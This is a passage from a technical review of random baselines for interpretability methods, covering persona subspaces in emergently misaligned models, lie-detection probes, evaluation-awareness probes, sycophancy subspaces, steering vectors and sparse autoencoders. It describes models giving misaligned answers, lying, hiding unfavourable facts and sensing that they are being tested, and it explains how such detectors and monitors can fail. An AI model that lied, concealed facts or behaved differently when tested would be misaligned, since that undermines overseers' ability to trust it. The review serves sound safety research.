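Nadaf also added the leading direction of the persona subspace to the original model, without further training. The strength α was the added vector's length as a fraction of the median activation length at each of the three layers. The control was a random vector of the same length.

| Strength α | Persona: misaligned | Persona: coherent | Random: misaligned | Random: coherent |
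|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0% | 100% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 0.15 | 0.3% | 100% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 0.20 | 5.6% | 100% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 19.8% | 100% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 0.30 | 45.4% | 98.1% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 0.50 | 5.4% | 4.7% | 1.6% | 86.9% |

At a strength of 0.3, the injected model gave more misaligned answers than the model trained on bad advice. It gave fewer at 0.5 because most of its answers had become incoherent, but 87% of the coherent ones were misaligned.

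The pushes had the same length but disturbed the model by different amounts. At a strength of 0.5, the random vector left most answers coherent, while the persona direction left almost none. It is fairer to compare the random vector at 0.5 with the persona direction at 0.3. The random vector damaged coherence more in that comparison, yet it produced 1.6% misaligned answers instead of 45.4%. Judging by coherence, then, unequal disturbance doesn't explain the persona direction's effect. Coherence is a cruder measure than KL divergence, but this comparison is better evidence than the flat results at lower strengths, where the random vector may have disturbed the model too little to affect anything.

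The exact rates depend on how Nadaf counts the answers. For the same 700 answers at a strength of 0.3, the rate rises from 45.4% to 58.3% if every answer has equal weight and answers close to the training topics are included. The random vector's rate is zero with both methods.

### What the random subspace did not match

Nadaf drew only one random subspace for all three training runs, so the p-value by rank alone is 1/2. The difference between 0.0% and 27.5% is large, but it doesn't show how much the result would vary across other random subspaces. In the Qwen3.6 experiment on leaking, one random vector changed the rate by 46 points, so a random direction with no effect doesn't guarantee that another would have none.

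As Nadaf acknowledges, the control also matched the persona subspace's rank but not its share of the activations' squared length, which averages 0.08% for random subspaces. Nadaf doesn't report the persona subspace's share, but the median projection onto at least one persona direction was 5% or more of the typical activation, compared with about 0.9% for a random direction. This follows from one of the study's checks, because Nadaf would have made injection the main experiment if every persona direction had fallen below 5%, and that didn't happen.

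*Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) reports a similar gap. A learned direction carried between 1.63% and 4.82% of the variance in five sets of activations, while 500 random directions averaged between 0.049% and 0.259%. Projecting out such a learned direction therefore removes at least six times as much variance as projecting out an average random one, whatever the learned direction represents.

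Nadaf's result may arise because the persona subspace is special, or because the training fails whenever researchers remove a subspace the model uses heavily. The comparison with the random subspace can't show which explanation is right, because the model hardly used that subspace.

### An activity-matched control

An activity-matched control would remove random subspaces that carry as much of the activations as the persona subspace does. For a subspace whose perpendicular unit directions are the columns of Q, researchers would first measure its share of the activations on the training texts:

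share(Q) = mean(‖Qᵀh‖²) / mean(‖h‖²)

They would then draw random rank-4 subspaces with nearly the same share at each of the three layers, and repeat the training with each one projected out. If misaligned answers stayed near 27%, the persona subspace would have passed a much harder test. If projecting out the random subspaces also reduced them to zero, the original result would be little evidence about personas.

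Random subspaces with a large enough share are hard to find. Luo and colleagues drew single directions by mixing the top eight principal components with random weights, and researchers could similarly draw four perpendicular directions from a larger set of components. But principal components usually describe variation around the average activation, whereas projecting out a subspace also removes part of the average. Researchers should therefore measure the share of each draw directly and discard those that don't match.

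Drawing random directions according to the covariance of the activations can also produce directions that are almost copies of each other. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) reports that a few dimensions in Llama and Qwen models can have such extreme values that they dominate the covariance, so nearly all the random directions point along them. The paper suggests leaving out the tokens with extreme activations and dividing each dimension by its standard deviation before drawing.

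It is simpler to keep the random directions isotropic and remove a larger amount along each one. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) did this for an axis between vision and language in Chameleon-7B. For every token, it scaled the removal along each of 20 random directions to match the length removed along the chosen axis. Removal along the chosen axis had an effect of 15.2 percentage points. The random directions had an average effect of −1.9 points, with a standard deviation of 3.6, and none matched the effect of the chosen axis.

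Scaling the removal along the random direction makes the two changes equal in size, but the scaled removal is no longer a projection. Suppose an activation extends 10 units along the chosen direction and 1 unit along the random one. Projecting out the chosen direction leaves 0 units along it. Subtracting 10 units along the random direction leaves −9, so the control adds a large new component instead of removing an existing one. It tests whether any change of that size has the same effect, but not whether removing other information does.

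*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) offers a solution for SAE features, which is to match the random control on norm. The researchers added features to a set in random order until their combined contribution to the residual stream had about the same norm as that of the chosen features, then removed the whole set. This removes something already present in the activations, but it doesn't guarantee the same rank, because the number of features may differ.

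Nadaf could also have used the style and topic subspaces as controls, since they already had rank 4 and came from the same procedure. They may not account for as much of the activations as the persona subspace, but they would come much closer than a random subspace. If projecting out the style subspace also prevented misalignment, that would be strong evidence against a special role for personas.

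Nineteen random subspaces would be enough to reach a p-value of 0.05, but each would need its own training run. Researchers could first project random subspaces out of a model that is already misaligned, which takes less compute because the model only has to generate new answers. The persona subspace has a smaller effect in this test, but researchers could easily run it with 99 random subspaces.

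Researchers should at least check that the random control has some effect. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), projecting out a random direction changed the wording of 42 of 50 answers in one test and 44 of 50 in another. The behaviour under study appeared in 19 answers in the first test and 23 in the second, compared with 21 and 23 without the projection. Because the projection changed the text, its small effect on the behaviour is more informative than the result of a control that might have done nothing.

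### Removing a persona can backfire

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found that persona directions matter during training, but that pushing a model away from them can make it worse. They trained other Qwen2.5 models on insecure code and bad medical advice. In the 32B model, projecting out the persona direction cut misaligned answers from 21% to 10%, while projecting out a random direction left the rate at its baseline. Adding one model's persona direction to another model that shared only its original pretraining led to 2.83% misaligned answers, compared with about 1.1% for random directions.

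Subtracting a multiple of the persona direction throughout training on bad medical advice raised the rate of misaligned answers from about 19% to 28% in the 32B model and from about 24% to 50% in the 7B model. Subtracting random directions at matched strength left the rates at or below the baseline. These results held across three training runs for each model size.

Projecting out a direction sets its component to zero, while subtracting a multiple of it can make the component strongly negative. Training may then compensate by pushing the model towards the persona, and this push remains in the weights when the subtraction stops. The random controls support the claim that the persona direction has a particular role in both experiments. They don't show whether intervening on it will make the model safer, since the chosen direction beat random ones both when misalignment fell and when it rose.

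### From activations to weights

Nadaf also tested whether the persona subspace controls how training changes the model's weights. Projecting it out of the weight updates left the share of misaligned answers almost unchanged, at 26.6% compared with 26.7% without the projection. So the training can produce misalignment without changing the weights along this subspace, even though it apparently depends on the subspace in the activations.

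A different rank-8 subspace, built from the weight changes of three misaligned models, did have an effect. When Nadaf prevented training from changing the weights within this subspace, the model's preference for misaligned answers fell by 0.541, compared with 0.149 for a random subspace. The random subspace's effect was also distinguishable from zero, so part of the fall came from constraining the weights at all. The evidence for the chosen subspace's effect is borderline, with a p-value of 0.033 when every test item counts separately and 0.052 when variants of the same question count as one.

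A realistic random baseline can be much higher than the one geometry predicts. Nadaf compared how training had shifted the activations of the three misaligned models and found a similarity of 0.90. Geometry predicts about 0.014 for random directions, but when Nadaf put random weight changes through the same calculation, the similarity was 0.11, about eight times as high. The observed 0.90 is still clearly above that.

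### Why every real text beats a random gradient

Beating a random direction says least in Nadaf's measurements of gradients. Let M be the log-probability of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned one, and let L be the loss on some training data. Nadaf calculated the first training step,

g = −sign(∇L)

and its cosine with ∇M, the change in the weights that raises M fastest. A positive cosine means that the first step makes misaligned answers relatively more likely.

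| Source of the step or weight change | Cosine with ∇M |
|---|---|
| Insecure code with the answers shuffled between prompts | 0.0316 |
| Ordinary chat | 0.0233 |
| Insecure code | 0.0192 |
| Secure code | 0.0182 |
| Insecure code presented as teaching material | 0.0178 |
| Complete training of three misaligned models | 0.0028 to 0.0037 |
| Random direction | 0.000003 |

The model has about 10¹⁰ trainable weights, so the cosine for a random direction has a standard deviation of about 1/√10¹⁰, or 0.00001. The cosines for insecure and secure code are both roughly 2,000 standard deviations above chance. The weight changes that made models misaligned have a much lower cosine than a first training step on harmless chat.

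Nadaf doesn't know why all these texts have a positive cosine. Comparing insecure code with the same code presented as teaching material is more useful, because only the apparent intent differs. Without the teaching context, the code had a higher cosine in 69% of the 75 groups of questions. The average difference was 0.0014 (95% confidence interval 0.0007 to 0.0021), or about 7% of the level that the two versions share.

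Even this difference did not predict which models would give more misaligned answers. Models trained on insecure code gave 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned answers, while those trained on insecure code presented as teaching material gave 4.5% to 8.0%.

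## Probes for values compared with random baselines

A probe only reads activations, so researchers judge it by how well its scores separate examples with a trait from examples without it. They usually report this as an AUROC, the chance that a positive example, such as a lie, scores higher than a negative one. Some random directions score well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, so 0.5 is often too low a baseline.

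A high AUROC shows that two groups of examples differ along the probe's direction. The difference may come from the trait, or from topic, length or wording. The model may not use this difference, and researchers can only find out by intervening, as in amnesic probing. A probe with a high AUROC can still be a poor detector. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) trained a probe that ranked one set of lies above honest answers with an AUROC of 0.936. When they set its threshold to flag 1% of answers to ordinary instructions, it caught none of the 139 lies.

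### What each baseline rules out

Shuffled labels are the easiest baseline to beat. Researchers randomly reassign the labels of the training examples, retrain the probe and test it on new examples. If the probe trained on the original labels does better, its score depends on a link between the labels and the activations. Any consistent difference between the labeled groups can provide that link, even one unrelated to the trait.

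Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, shows that near-perfect separation can be weak evidence that a probe detects honesty. Zolfaghari trained one copy of each of five models on correct answers and another on plausible wrong ones, then trained probes to tell the copies' activations apart. The best probes had an AUROC of at least 0.9997 in every model, while shuffled labels gave 0.495 to 0.500. But when two copies of each model were trained on random subsets of data that had nothing to do with honesty, probes still separated them with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00.

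The second comparison applies the same procedure to an invented concept, a distinction with no meaning. It shows that a nearly perfect score is normal for any two separately trained copies. Zolfaghari argues that the honesty signal is largely distinct because its direction had an average cosine of less than 0.05 with the direction that separates the unrelated copies. However, each pair of copies may differ along its own direction, so we would also expect a low cosine if the "honesty" direction were just another such difference. When Zolfaghari reworded the questions, the AUROC of the honesty direction fell to between 0.52 and 0.59.

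John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 because some probes are powerful enough to learn almost any labelling. Researchers train the same kind of probe on randomized labels and report how much better it does on the real ones, a difference called selectivity (Noël 2026, *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*). *Refit the Probe* (2026) used ten permutations of the labels across three model seeds. On a task with nested brackets, control probes averaged about 24% accuracy, no better than guessing from a token's position, while the real probes reached 100%, giving a selectivity of about 76 percentage points. Noël points out that control tasks don't transfer directly to difference-in-means directions, because researchers build these from separate examples and don't fit them to the test data. Such directions also need to be compared with other directions.

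Testing a probe on an untrained network shows whether it depends on anything the model has learned. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) trained four kinds of probe to separate true from false statements about animals in Llama-3.1-8B. All four had an AUROC of 1.0 with the model's trained weights, compared with 0.50, 0.52, 0.58 and 0.50 with random weights. The probes therefore depend on something the model learned in training, but that could be something that merely correlates with truth.

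*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) projected activations onto 64 random directions and trained a probe on the result. The paper describes this as a test of how much information survives compression. It is not a chance baseline, because the projection keeps part of the original signal. The study also trained a classifier on short character sequences from the text, without using the model. This is often the more useful comparison for values, because it shows how much can be predicted from the wording alone.

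### How well a random direction separates two groups

Suppose that the average activations of two groups are a distance Δ apart, and that single activations scatter around their group's average with a standard deviation of σ in every direction. Let u be the unit vector from one average to the other and r a random unit vector. Along r, the averages differ by Δ(r·u), and the cosine r·u has a standard deviation of 1/√d. A typical random direction therefore separates the groups by

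s ≈ Δ / (σ√d)

standard deviations. If the scatter is normal, the difference between one positive and one negative score has a mean of s and a standard deviation of √2, both in units of σ. The chance that this difference is above zero is

AUROC = Φ(s/√2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

Suppose the activations have d = 4,096 dimensions and the two class means are Δ = 3σ apart. The direction u that joins the means then has an AUROC of 0.983. Along a typical random direction, the means are only s = 3/64 ≈ 0.047 standard deviations apart, which gives an AUROC of 0.513. Only one random direction in 40 exceeds 0.526, and the best of 1,000 averages about 0.54. Almost any real signal would therefore beat the random directions here.

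The equal scatter is not realistic. Let V be the total variance within a group, summed over all dimensions. A random direction has on average V/d of it, so the number of dimensions cancels:

s ≈ (Δ/√d) / √(V/d) = Δ/√V

Suppose the scatter is still σ in ten dimensions, including u, but only σ/10 in the other 4,086. The AUROC of u is still 0.983, but V falls from 4,096σ² to about 51σ². A typical random direction now has an AUROC of 0.62, one in 40 exceeds 0.71, and the best of 1,000 averages about 0.81. The random directions do better because there is much less scatter along most of them, not because they are more similar to u.

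Searching over layers raises the baseline too. In the second example, if researchers drew one random direction at each of 40 layers and reported only the highest AUROC, it would average about 0.73. Ignoring each direction's sign would raise that average further.

*Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) ranked vectors inside a model by how accurately their activity identified true answers. Most were close to chance, but a minority were well above it and others well below. Each vector was tested on at least 1,000 questions, so the highest scores are very unlikely to be due to chance, but they don't show whether the best vectors represent truth or only correlate with it.

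A chosen direction's AUROC has to be compared with the spread of AUROCs among random directions rather than their average, which is 0.5 for any model and any trait. Reversing a direction changes its AUROC from a to 1 − a, and a direction and its reverse are equally likely to be drawn.

### Lie detectors against 1,000 random directions

Al Zami and colleagues measured how much random directions vary in their ability to detect deception. They had Llama-3.3-70B play deceptive and honest roles, and took the difference between the mean activations for each as a persona direction. At the model's middle layer, they compared this direction with 1,000 random isotropic directions on the same examples. Across the models and datasets they tested, the 97.5th percentile of the random directions' AUROCs ranged from 0.58 to 0.96.

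The random directions did especially well on a dataset in which the model, under pressure, denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question. A persona direction built from 15 published roles scored 0.593. After Al Zami and colleagues added ten roles about knowing and denying, the extended direction scored 0.912, still below the 97.5th percentile of the random directions, 0.926. Most of the lies were denials such as "I do not know the answer", while only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers were. Checking only whether an answer denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916.

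By the formula above, a percentile of 0.926 means that Δ is about as large as √V, so the averages of the two groups are roughly as far apart as a typical activation is from its own group's average. A difference this large can be detected along many directions.

Al Zami and colleagues compared lies with honest denials that used the same words. They also built a knowledge direction by taking the difference in means between questions the model could answer and questions nobody could answer, each followed by the same denial.

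| Model | Published persona direction | Extended persona direction | Knowledge direction | Random 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.715 | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.784 | 0.760 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.504 | 0.518 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.484 | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The knowledge direction beat the random percentile in three of the four models, though only narrowly in Qwen. Among the persona directions, only the published one in Mistral clearly beat it. For Gemma, only the opening sentence was identical, and there were just 34 lies.

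Even with identical wording, random directions did better than the small sample alone would explain. Llama had 78 lies and 112 honest denials. With m positive and n negative examples and no real difference between them, an AUROC has a standard deviation of √((m + n + 1)/(12mn)), which is 0.043 here. The 97.5th percentile for random directions would then be about 0.58, but it was 0.733. The gap probably arises because the lies and the honest denials answered different questions. For the same reason, the knowledge direction may detect something about the questions rather than whether the model knows the answer.

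For a stricter control, Al Zami and colleagues drew 35 random roles from the 274 that Lu and colleagues had released with the Assistant Axis. They processed these roles the same way and split them at random into groups of the same sizes as the deceptive and honest ones. On a separate set of lies, the extended persona direction scored 0.977, while the random splits had a median of 0.804 and a 97.5th percentile of 0.955. A contrast between arbitrary roles can therefore detect lies fairly well. The extended direction passed four of six such tests. It failed on the dataset of denials, where the random 97.5th percentile was 0.938, and random extra roles often improved on the published direction by at least as much as it did. All the random splits used the same 35 roles, so another draw might give somewhat different thresholds.

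The results were weaker on eight datasets from a lie-detection competition. The sum of the extended persona direction and the knowledge direction exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the random baseline on three of them, once by only 0.001. An ordinary probe, trained on statements a model made when told to be honest or to lie, exceeded it on six, but by less than 0.01 on three of those.

### Probes for awareness of being tested

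Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built difference-in-means directions from 16 pairs of prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They tested whether the directions could separate real user requests from prompts in an honesty benchmark. In all six models, the AUROC was above 0.7 at the best layer, while random directions stayed near 0.5 at every layer over ten seeds. If the random figures are averages, they would be near 0.5 whatever the probe detects. A fairer test would compare the probe's best layer with the best layer of each random draw.

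Heidari and colleagues also checked whether the probe's score predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention being tested. Its strongest correlation with a judge's ratings was 0.188, in Qwen3-32B, where random directions reached 0.134. In four of the six models, random directions had a higher peak correlation than the probe. The comparison favoured random directions because the reported figure for them was the maximum over ten seeds. The judge also gave at least 93.9% of answers the lowest rating, which leaves little variation for any direction to predict.

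*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) trained 480 probes, one for each combination of 80 layers and six datasets, and kept the best layer for each dataset. It compared its probes with simple classifiers based on prompt length or special tokens, and with control probes drawn from a normal distribution with the same statistics as the trained probe. The control probes used the layer already chosen for the trained probe, so they did not benefit from the same search over layers.

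The dataset that the 2025 study used to choose its layers has a serious format problem. Noël points out that its test examples are artificial multiple-choice questions, while the others are real user requests. In Noël's experiments, a direction built to contain no information about evaluation still reproduced a substantial part of the published scores.

A direction also depends on the wording of the prompts used to build it. Noël combined six ways of announcing a test with six ways of suggesting ordinary use and built a direction from each of the 36 combinations. Directions from different combinations had an average cosine of 0.37, compared with 0.9995 for the same combination across different tasks. In four Qwen2.5 models, changing only the wording for ordinary use moved the correlation between model size and AUROC from +0.94 to −0.82. A cosine of 0.37 is far above chance for isotropic directions,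 so comparing against random directions would not have revealed how heavily the score depends on wording.

### Random splits of the same data

The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion of a subspace comparison. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, the subspaces for sycophantic and factual agreement had a similarity of 0.153. Random splits of the same activations averaged 0.317, which is 7.86 standard deviations higher, so by that baseline the two subspaces are unusually far apart. But isotropic subspaces of rank 10 in 4,096 dimensions would have an average similarity of about 0.0024, and by that baseline the two are unusually close.

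The random splits are the better baseline for testing whether the two kinds of agreement differ, because all the prompts share a format and a task, which makes any two groups of them similar. However, the random splits also mix the topics. The sycophantic prompts were mostly about preferences, such as cats or dogs, while the factual ones were about facts such as the shape of the Earth, so the difference in topic alone could produce the low similarity.

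The effective sample is also smaller than the number of trials. The study recorded activations before the model began to answer, so repeated trials of one prompt should give the same activation, and the seven sycophantic topics supply at most 14 different prompts. Comparing groups of topics within each kind of agreement would show how much changing the topic reduces similarity.

### An audit with several controls

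In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) require a concept to meet several conditions together. Its direction must make words for the concept more likely than words for a paired one, such as Paris rather than Tokyo, and random directions must not. The paired concept's direction must have the opposite effect. The results must also beat those from shuffled labels or invented concepts. They gave all directions the same length as a fraction of the typical activation, and chose the layer and strength using different concepts from those they tested.

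In five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, 71% to 100% of 24 concepts passed the audit. It used only five random directions, too few for a strong test on their own. Most of the concepts were cities, people, objects and animals. Abstract concepts such as freedom and justice had the weakest effects in Qwen3-8B, averaging 7.5 versus 20.4 for objects, so a direction for a value such as honesty may well do worse than the pass rates suggest.

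Wu and colleagues also looked for single neurons that respond to one concept. On the examples used to select them, the best neurons separated the concept from others by about six standard deviations. On new examples, the separation fell to about two, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.92 under the normal model above. For several concepts, however, the separation was below the level for invented concepts.

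### Good detectors that steer the wrong way

A direction that detects a trait very well can still suppress that trait when researchers add the direction to a model's activations. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found such directions in the outputs of attention heads, using difference-in-means vectors for corrigibility, wealth-seeking, short-sightedness, refusal and truthfulness. In Qwen 2.5 14B, one direction detected wealth-seeking with an AUROC of 0.97, but adding more of that direction made the model choose wealth-seeking answers less often.

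Torop and colleagues selected 45 inverted directions, three for each of the 15 combinations of model and concept, and confirmed the effect of many of them on separate test questions. This shows that such directions exist in all three models, but not how common they are, because the researchers searched for the strongest cases.

Reading and steering depend on different properties of a direction. For a unit direction v, let μ₊ and μ₋ be the average activations with and without the trait, Σ the covariance within each group, and g the gradient of the behaviour score:

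- reading depends on v·(μ₊ − μ₋) / √(vᵀΣv)
- steering with a small push depends on g·v

The first expression describes how activations differ between texts, and the second describes how the model responds to a change in activations. The two can have opposite signs. Suppose a trait raises one head's reading by 2 and another's by 5, and later layers subtract the first reading from the second. Both heads detect the trait, and the model's score rises by 3 when the trait is present. But adding 2 to the first head's reading alone lowers the score by 2.

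Torop and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this. Adding a normal direction usually shifted the readings of later heads toward the trait being present, and adding an inverted one shifted them the other way. The sign of this shift alone distinguished normal from inverted directions with 82% accuracy. They then used this sign to decide which heads to steer in reverse in Li and colleagues' inference-time intervention, which improved the result in 27 of 30 experiments.

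Subspace overlap can be just as misleading about how specific a steering effect is. In the sycophancy study, the steering direction overlapped about equally with both subspaces, but steering reduced sycophantic agreement by 88.9% and agreement with correct facts by only 14.3%, a difference of 74.6 points. In a random-direction control on some of the prompts, the difference was 7.3 points.

Al Zami and colleagues compared how well their ordinary probe and the extended persona direction detect lies and steer the model. On the separate set of lies, the two detected lies about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.971 for the probe and 0.977 for the persona direction. They then steered the model in 27 scenarios where it had a reason to hide an unfavourable fact. The persona direction lowered the average disclosure score from 0.48 to 0.20, but the probe's direction lowered it only to 0.39, a change that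 could be due to chance. Steering with two random directions gave scores of 0.48 and 0.52.

The steering result is much less certain than the reading result because it used only two random directions, compared with 1,000 for reading. Torop and colleagues report no random directions for their inverted vectors, so it is unclear how often adding a random vector at the same heads would suppress a trait as strongly. Such a test would need to count large effects of either sign, because the AUROC can't be used to predict which way a direction will steer.

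## Feature attribution compared with random directions

Attribution measures how fast an output starts to change when an activation moves along a direction. Let F be a score computed from the output, such as the log-probability of a flattering answer minus that of a frank one. The attribution to a unit direction u is

A(u) = lim (F(h + εu) − F(h)) / ε = g·u

as the step ε shrinks to zero. Here g is the gradient of F with respect to the activation h, so the attribution is the gradient's component along u. With g = (3, 1) and u = (0.6, 0.8), A is 2.6, and a step of 0.1 along u should raise F by about 0.26.

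Testing random directions this way takes very little compute. Once researchers have the gradient g, each further direction takes one dot product, whereas steering requires new text for every direction. But isotropic random directions are very easy to beat, because nearly all of them are almost perpendicular to g.

### Concept vectors and random images

Attribution to a named direction, with a test against chance, goes back to work on image classifiers. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which can measure, for example, how much a network's "zebra" score depends on stripes. It has five steps:

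1. Collect images of striped things and a batch of random images.
2. Train a linear classifier to tell their activations apart at one layer. The concept vector v is the unit vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary.
3. For every zebra image, calculate the sensitivity S = g·v, where g is the gradient of the zebra score.
4. Calculate the TCAV score, which is the share of zebra images with a positive S.
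5. Repeat with new random images, typically 500 times, and use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5.

Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8) and four zebra images have gradients (3, 1), (1, −0.5), (−1, 2) and (1, −1). The sensitivities are 2.6, 0.2, 1.0 and −0.2. Three of the four are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75.

Kim and colleagues tested against 0.5, but researchers can also replace the striped images with random ones and compare the two sets of scores. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes a t-test of this kind that uses the average sensitivity (0.9 in the example above) instead of the share of sensitivities that are positive.

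The two tests can disagree. Suppose that five runs give these TCAV scores:

| Concept images | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Random | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The striped scores differ from 0.5 with high significance (t = 10.6). They don't differ significantly from the random scores (t = 1.8, p about 0.15), because the random scores vary so much. With 500 runs and the same spread, the second test would also be highly significant (t about 17.6), even though three of the five random vectors are further from 0.5 than the striped average. The t-test compares averages, and more runs make those averages more precise without making the striped vector any more unusual. Ranking the striped vector among the random ones, as in the Monte Carlo p-value, tests whether it stands out.

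Random vectors can easily get extreme TCAV scores because the score uses only the sign of each sensitivity. If all zebra images had the same gradient, the sensitivity to any given vector would have the same sign for every image, so that vector would score exactly 0 or 1. Even a random vector with almost no effect could score 1. The average sensitivity avoids this problem because it takes size into account.

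### Why 500 runs are not 500 pieces of evidence

The runs for one concept aren't independent, because they all use the same striped and zebra images and differ only in the random images. If the striped images all happen to have green backgrounds, all 500 concept vectors will partly represent green, and their agreement will count as evidence about stripes in the t-test.

Kim and colleagues introduced the test to catch meaningless concepts, since even a random set of images produces a concept vector. But a random set that stays fixed across runs can pass. Suppose the scores from two such runs have a correlation of 0.5. The true standard deviation of the average over 500 runs is then about 0.71 times that of a single score, but the t-test estimates it at 0.03 times. This makes the t-statistic about 22 times too large, so a meaningless concept would pass more than 90% of the time. One remedy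 is to draw new images for the random concept and a different subset of the striped images for each run. Researchers who keep each set of concept images fixed should average its runs first and count the set as one draw.

Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV on a problem where they had a good idea of the right answer. They trained four networks on pictures with captions, each with a different rate of wrong captions, then removed the captions to see which networks depended on them. The TCAV scores closely matched the results. When 50 people looked at maps of the pixels that mattered to the networks, they correctly picked the more important of image and caption only 52% of the time, about the same as guessing.

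### Scrambling the model instead of the direction

Such maps, called saliency maps, can look convincing even when they have little to do with what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. First, they replaced the network's weights with random ones, layer by layer starting from the output, and compared the maps before and after. Second, they shuffled the training labels, trained a new network until it had memorized them, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

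Plain gradients and GradCAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, gave nearly the same map however the weights were changed. Adebayo and colleagues point out that its maps resemble the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

The result for maps that multiply the gradient by the input depends on whether researchers keep the signs of the map's values. After randomization, the outline of a bird was still visible because the input contains the outline. But the signs changed so much that the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero once the top layers were random.

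The result also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed as well as plain gradients did. If a picture contains a single object, a method may highlight that object for both a trained network and a random one, so similar maps don't prove that the method ignores the model.

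Random directions and random weights test different claims. Random directions show whether another direction would have received the same attribution, and random weights show whether the attribution depends on what the model has learned. Both matter for a common score in language models, the reading multiplied by the gradient's component:

(h·u)(g·u)

Randomizing only the layers after h changes the gradient but not the reading h·u, so a list of the tokens with the largest scores could look much the same as before.

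### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

SAE features may themselves be partly arbitrary, which is a further problem for attributions to them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, even though they reproduced 71% of the variance, while the fourth recovered 43% of the directions.

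They then trained autoencoders on real activations with some parts fixed at random values. An autoencoder has an encoder, which computes how active each feature is, and a decoder, which holds the feature directions. The table shows results for one design at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Probing means identifying a concept from the single best feature, and editing means changing one fact about something without changing other facts about it.

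| Version | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Directions kept close to random ones | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Fixed isotropic directions | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| Fixed covariance-matched directions | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained autoencoders, but they choose the best baseline separately for each measure. Truly random directions came close to the trained autoencoders on probing but did clearly worse on editing. Across all models and designs, with three training seeds each, the fully trained version was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

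The version that matched the trained one on editing was only partly random, since its directions just had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a direction has practically no chance of lying that close to any given true feature, but it doesn't need to be that close. If w is the random starting direction and f is a true feature perpendicular to it, 0.8w + 0.6f satisfies the rule and has a cosine of 0.6 with f. In the anti-sycophancy experiment on Qwen3-14B, random directions with a cosine of about 0.5 had 85% of the chosen direction's effect. The baseline may therefore do well because it has learned a good deal.

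The probing result is more worrying because researchers pick the best of 73,728 features for each concept, and among that many random directions, some will correlate with almost any concept. So finding one SAE feature that detects flattery is weak evidence that the autoencoder has isolated flattery.

### Convincing labels from untrained networks

People usually name an SAE feature by looking at texts that activate it, and then test the name by having a language model use it to predict which other texts will activate the feature. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this procedure to SAEs trained on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. In the larger models, predictions based on the names were about as accurate for the random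 copies as for the trained models. As a negative control, they gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, and accuracy fell to nearly chance.

In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in the random copies mostly kept responding to one or a few. A random network still carries information about which word it received, so an autoencoder can find a feature for the word "wonderful". Someone could easily label this feature "flattery", and the label would predict its activations fairly well. A better test would check whether the feature activates on flattery that avoids words like "wonderful", and whether it stays inactive when those words appear in text that isn't flattering.

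Another useful control is to test each feature against the wrong name. *SAE-Audit* (2026), a study of clinical-trial predictions, compared SAE features with single neurons and with 65,536 random directions. A language model named each feature and wrote passages to match the name. When each feature was scored on passages written for a different feature's name, SAE features scored only 2% to 4%, while neurons and random directions scored 36% to 66%. By this measure, SAE features were far more selective than random directions. A random direction gives a positive value on about half of all tokens, so it can appear to match almost any name.

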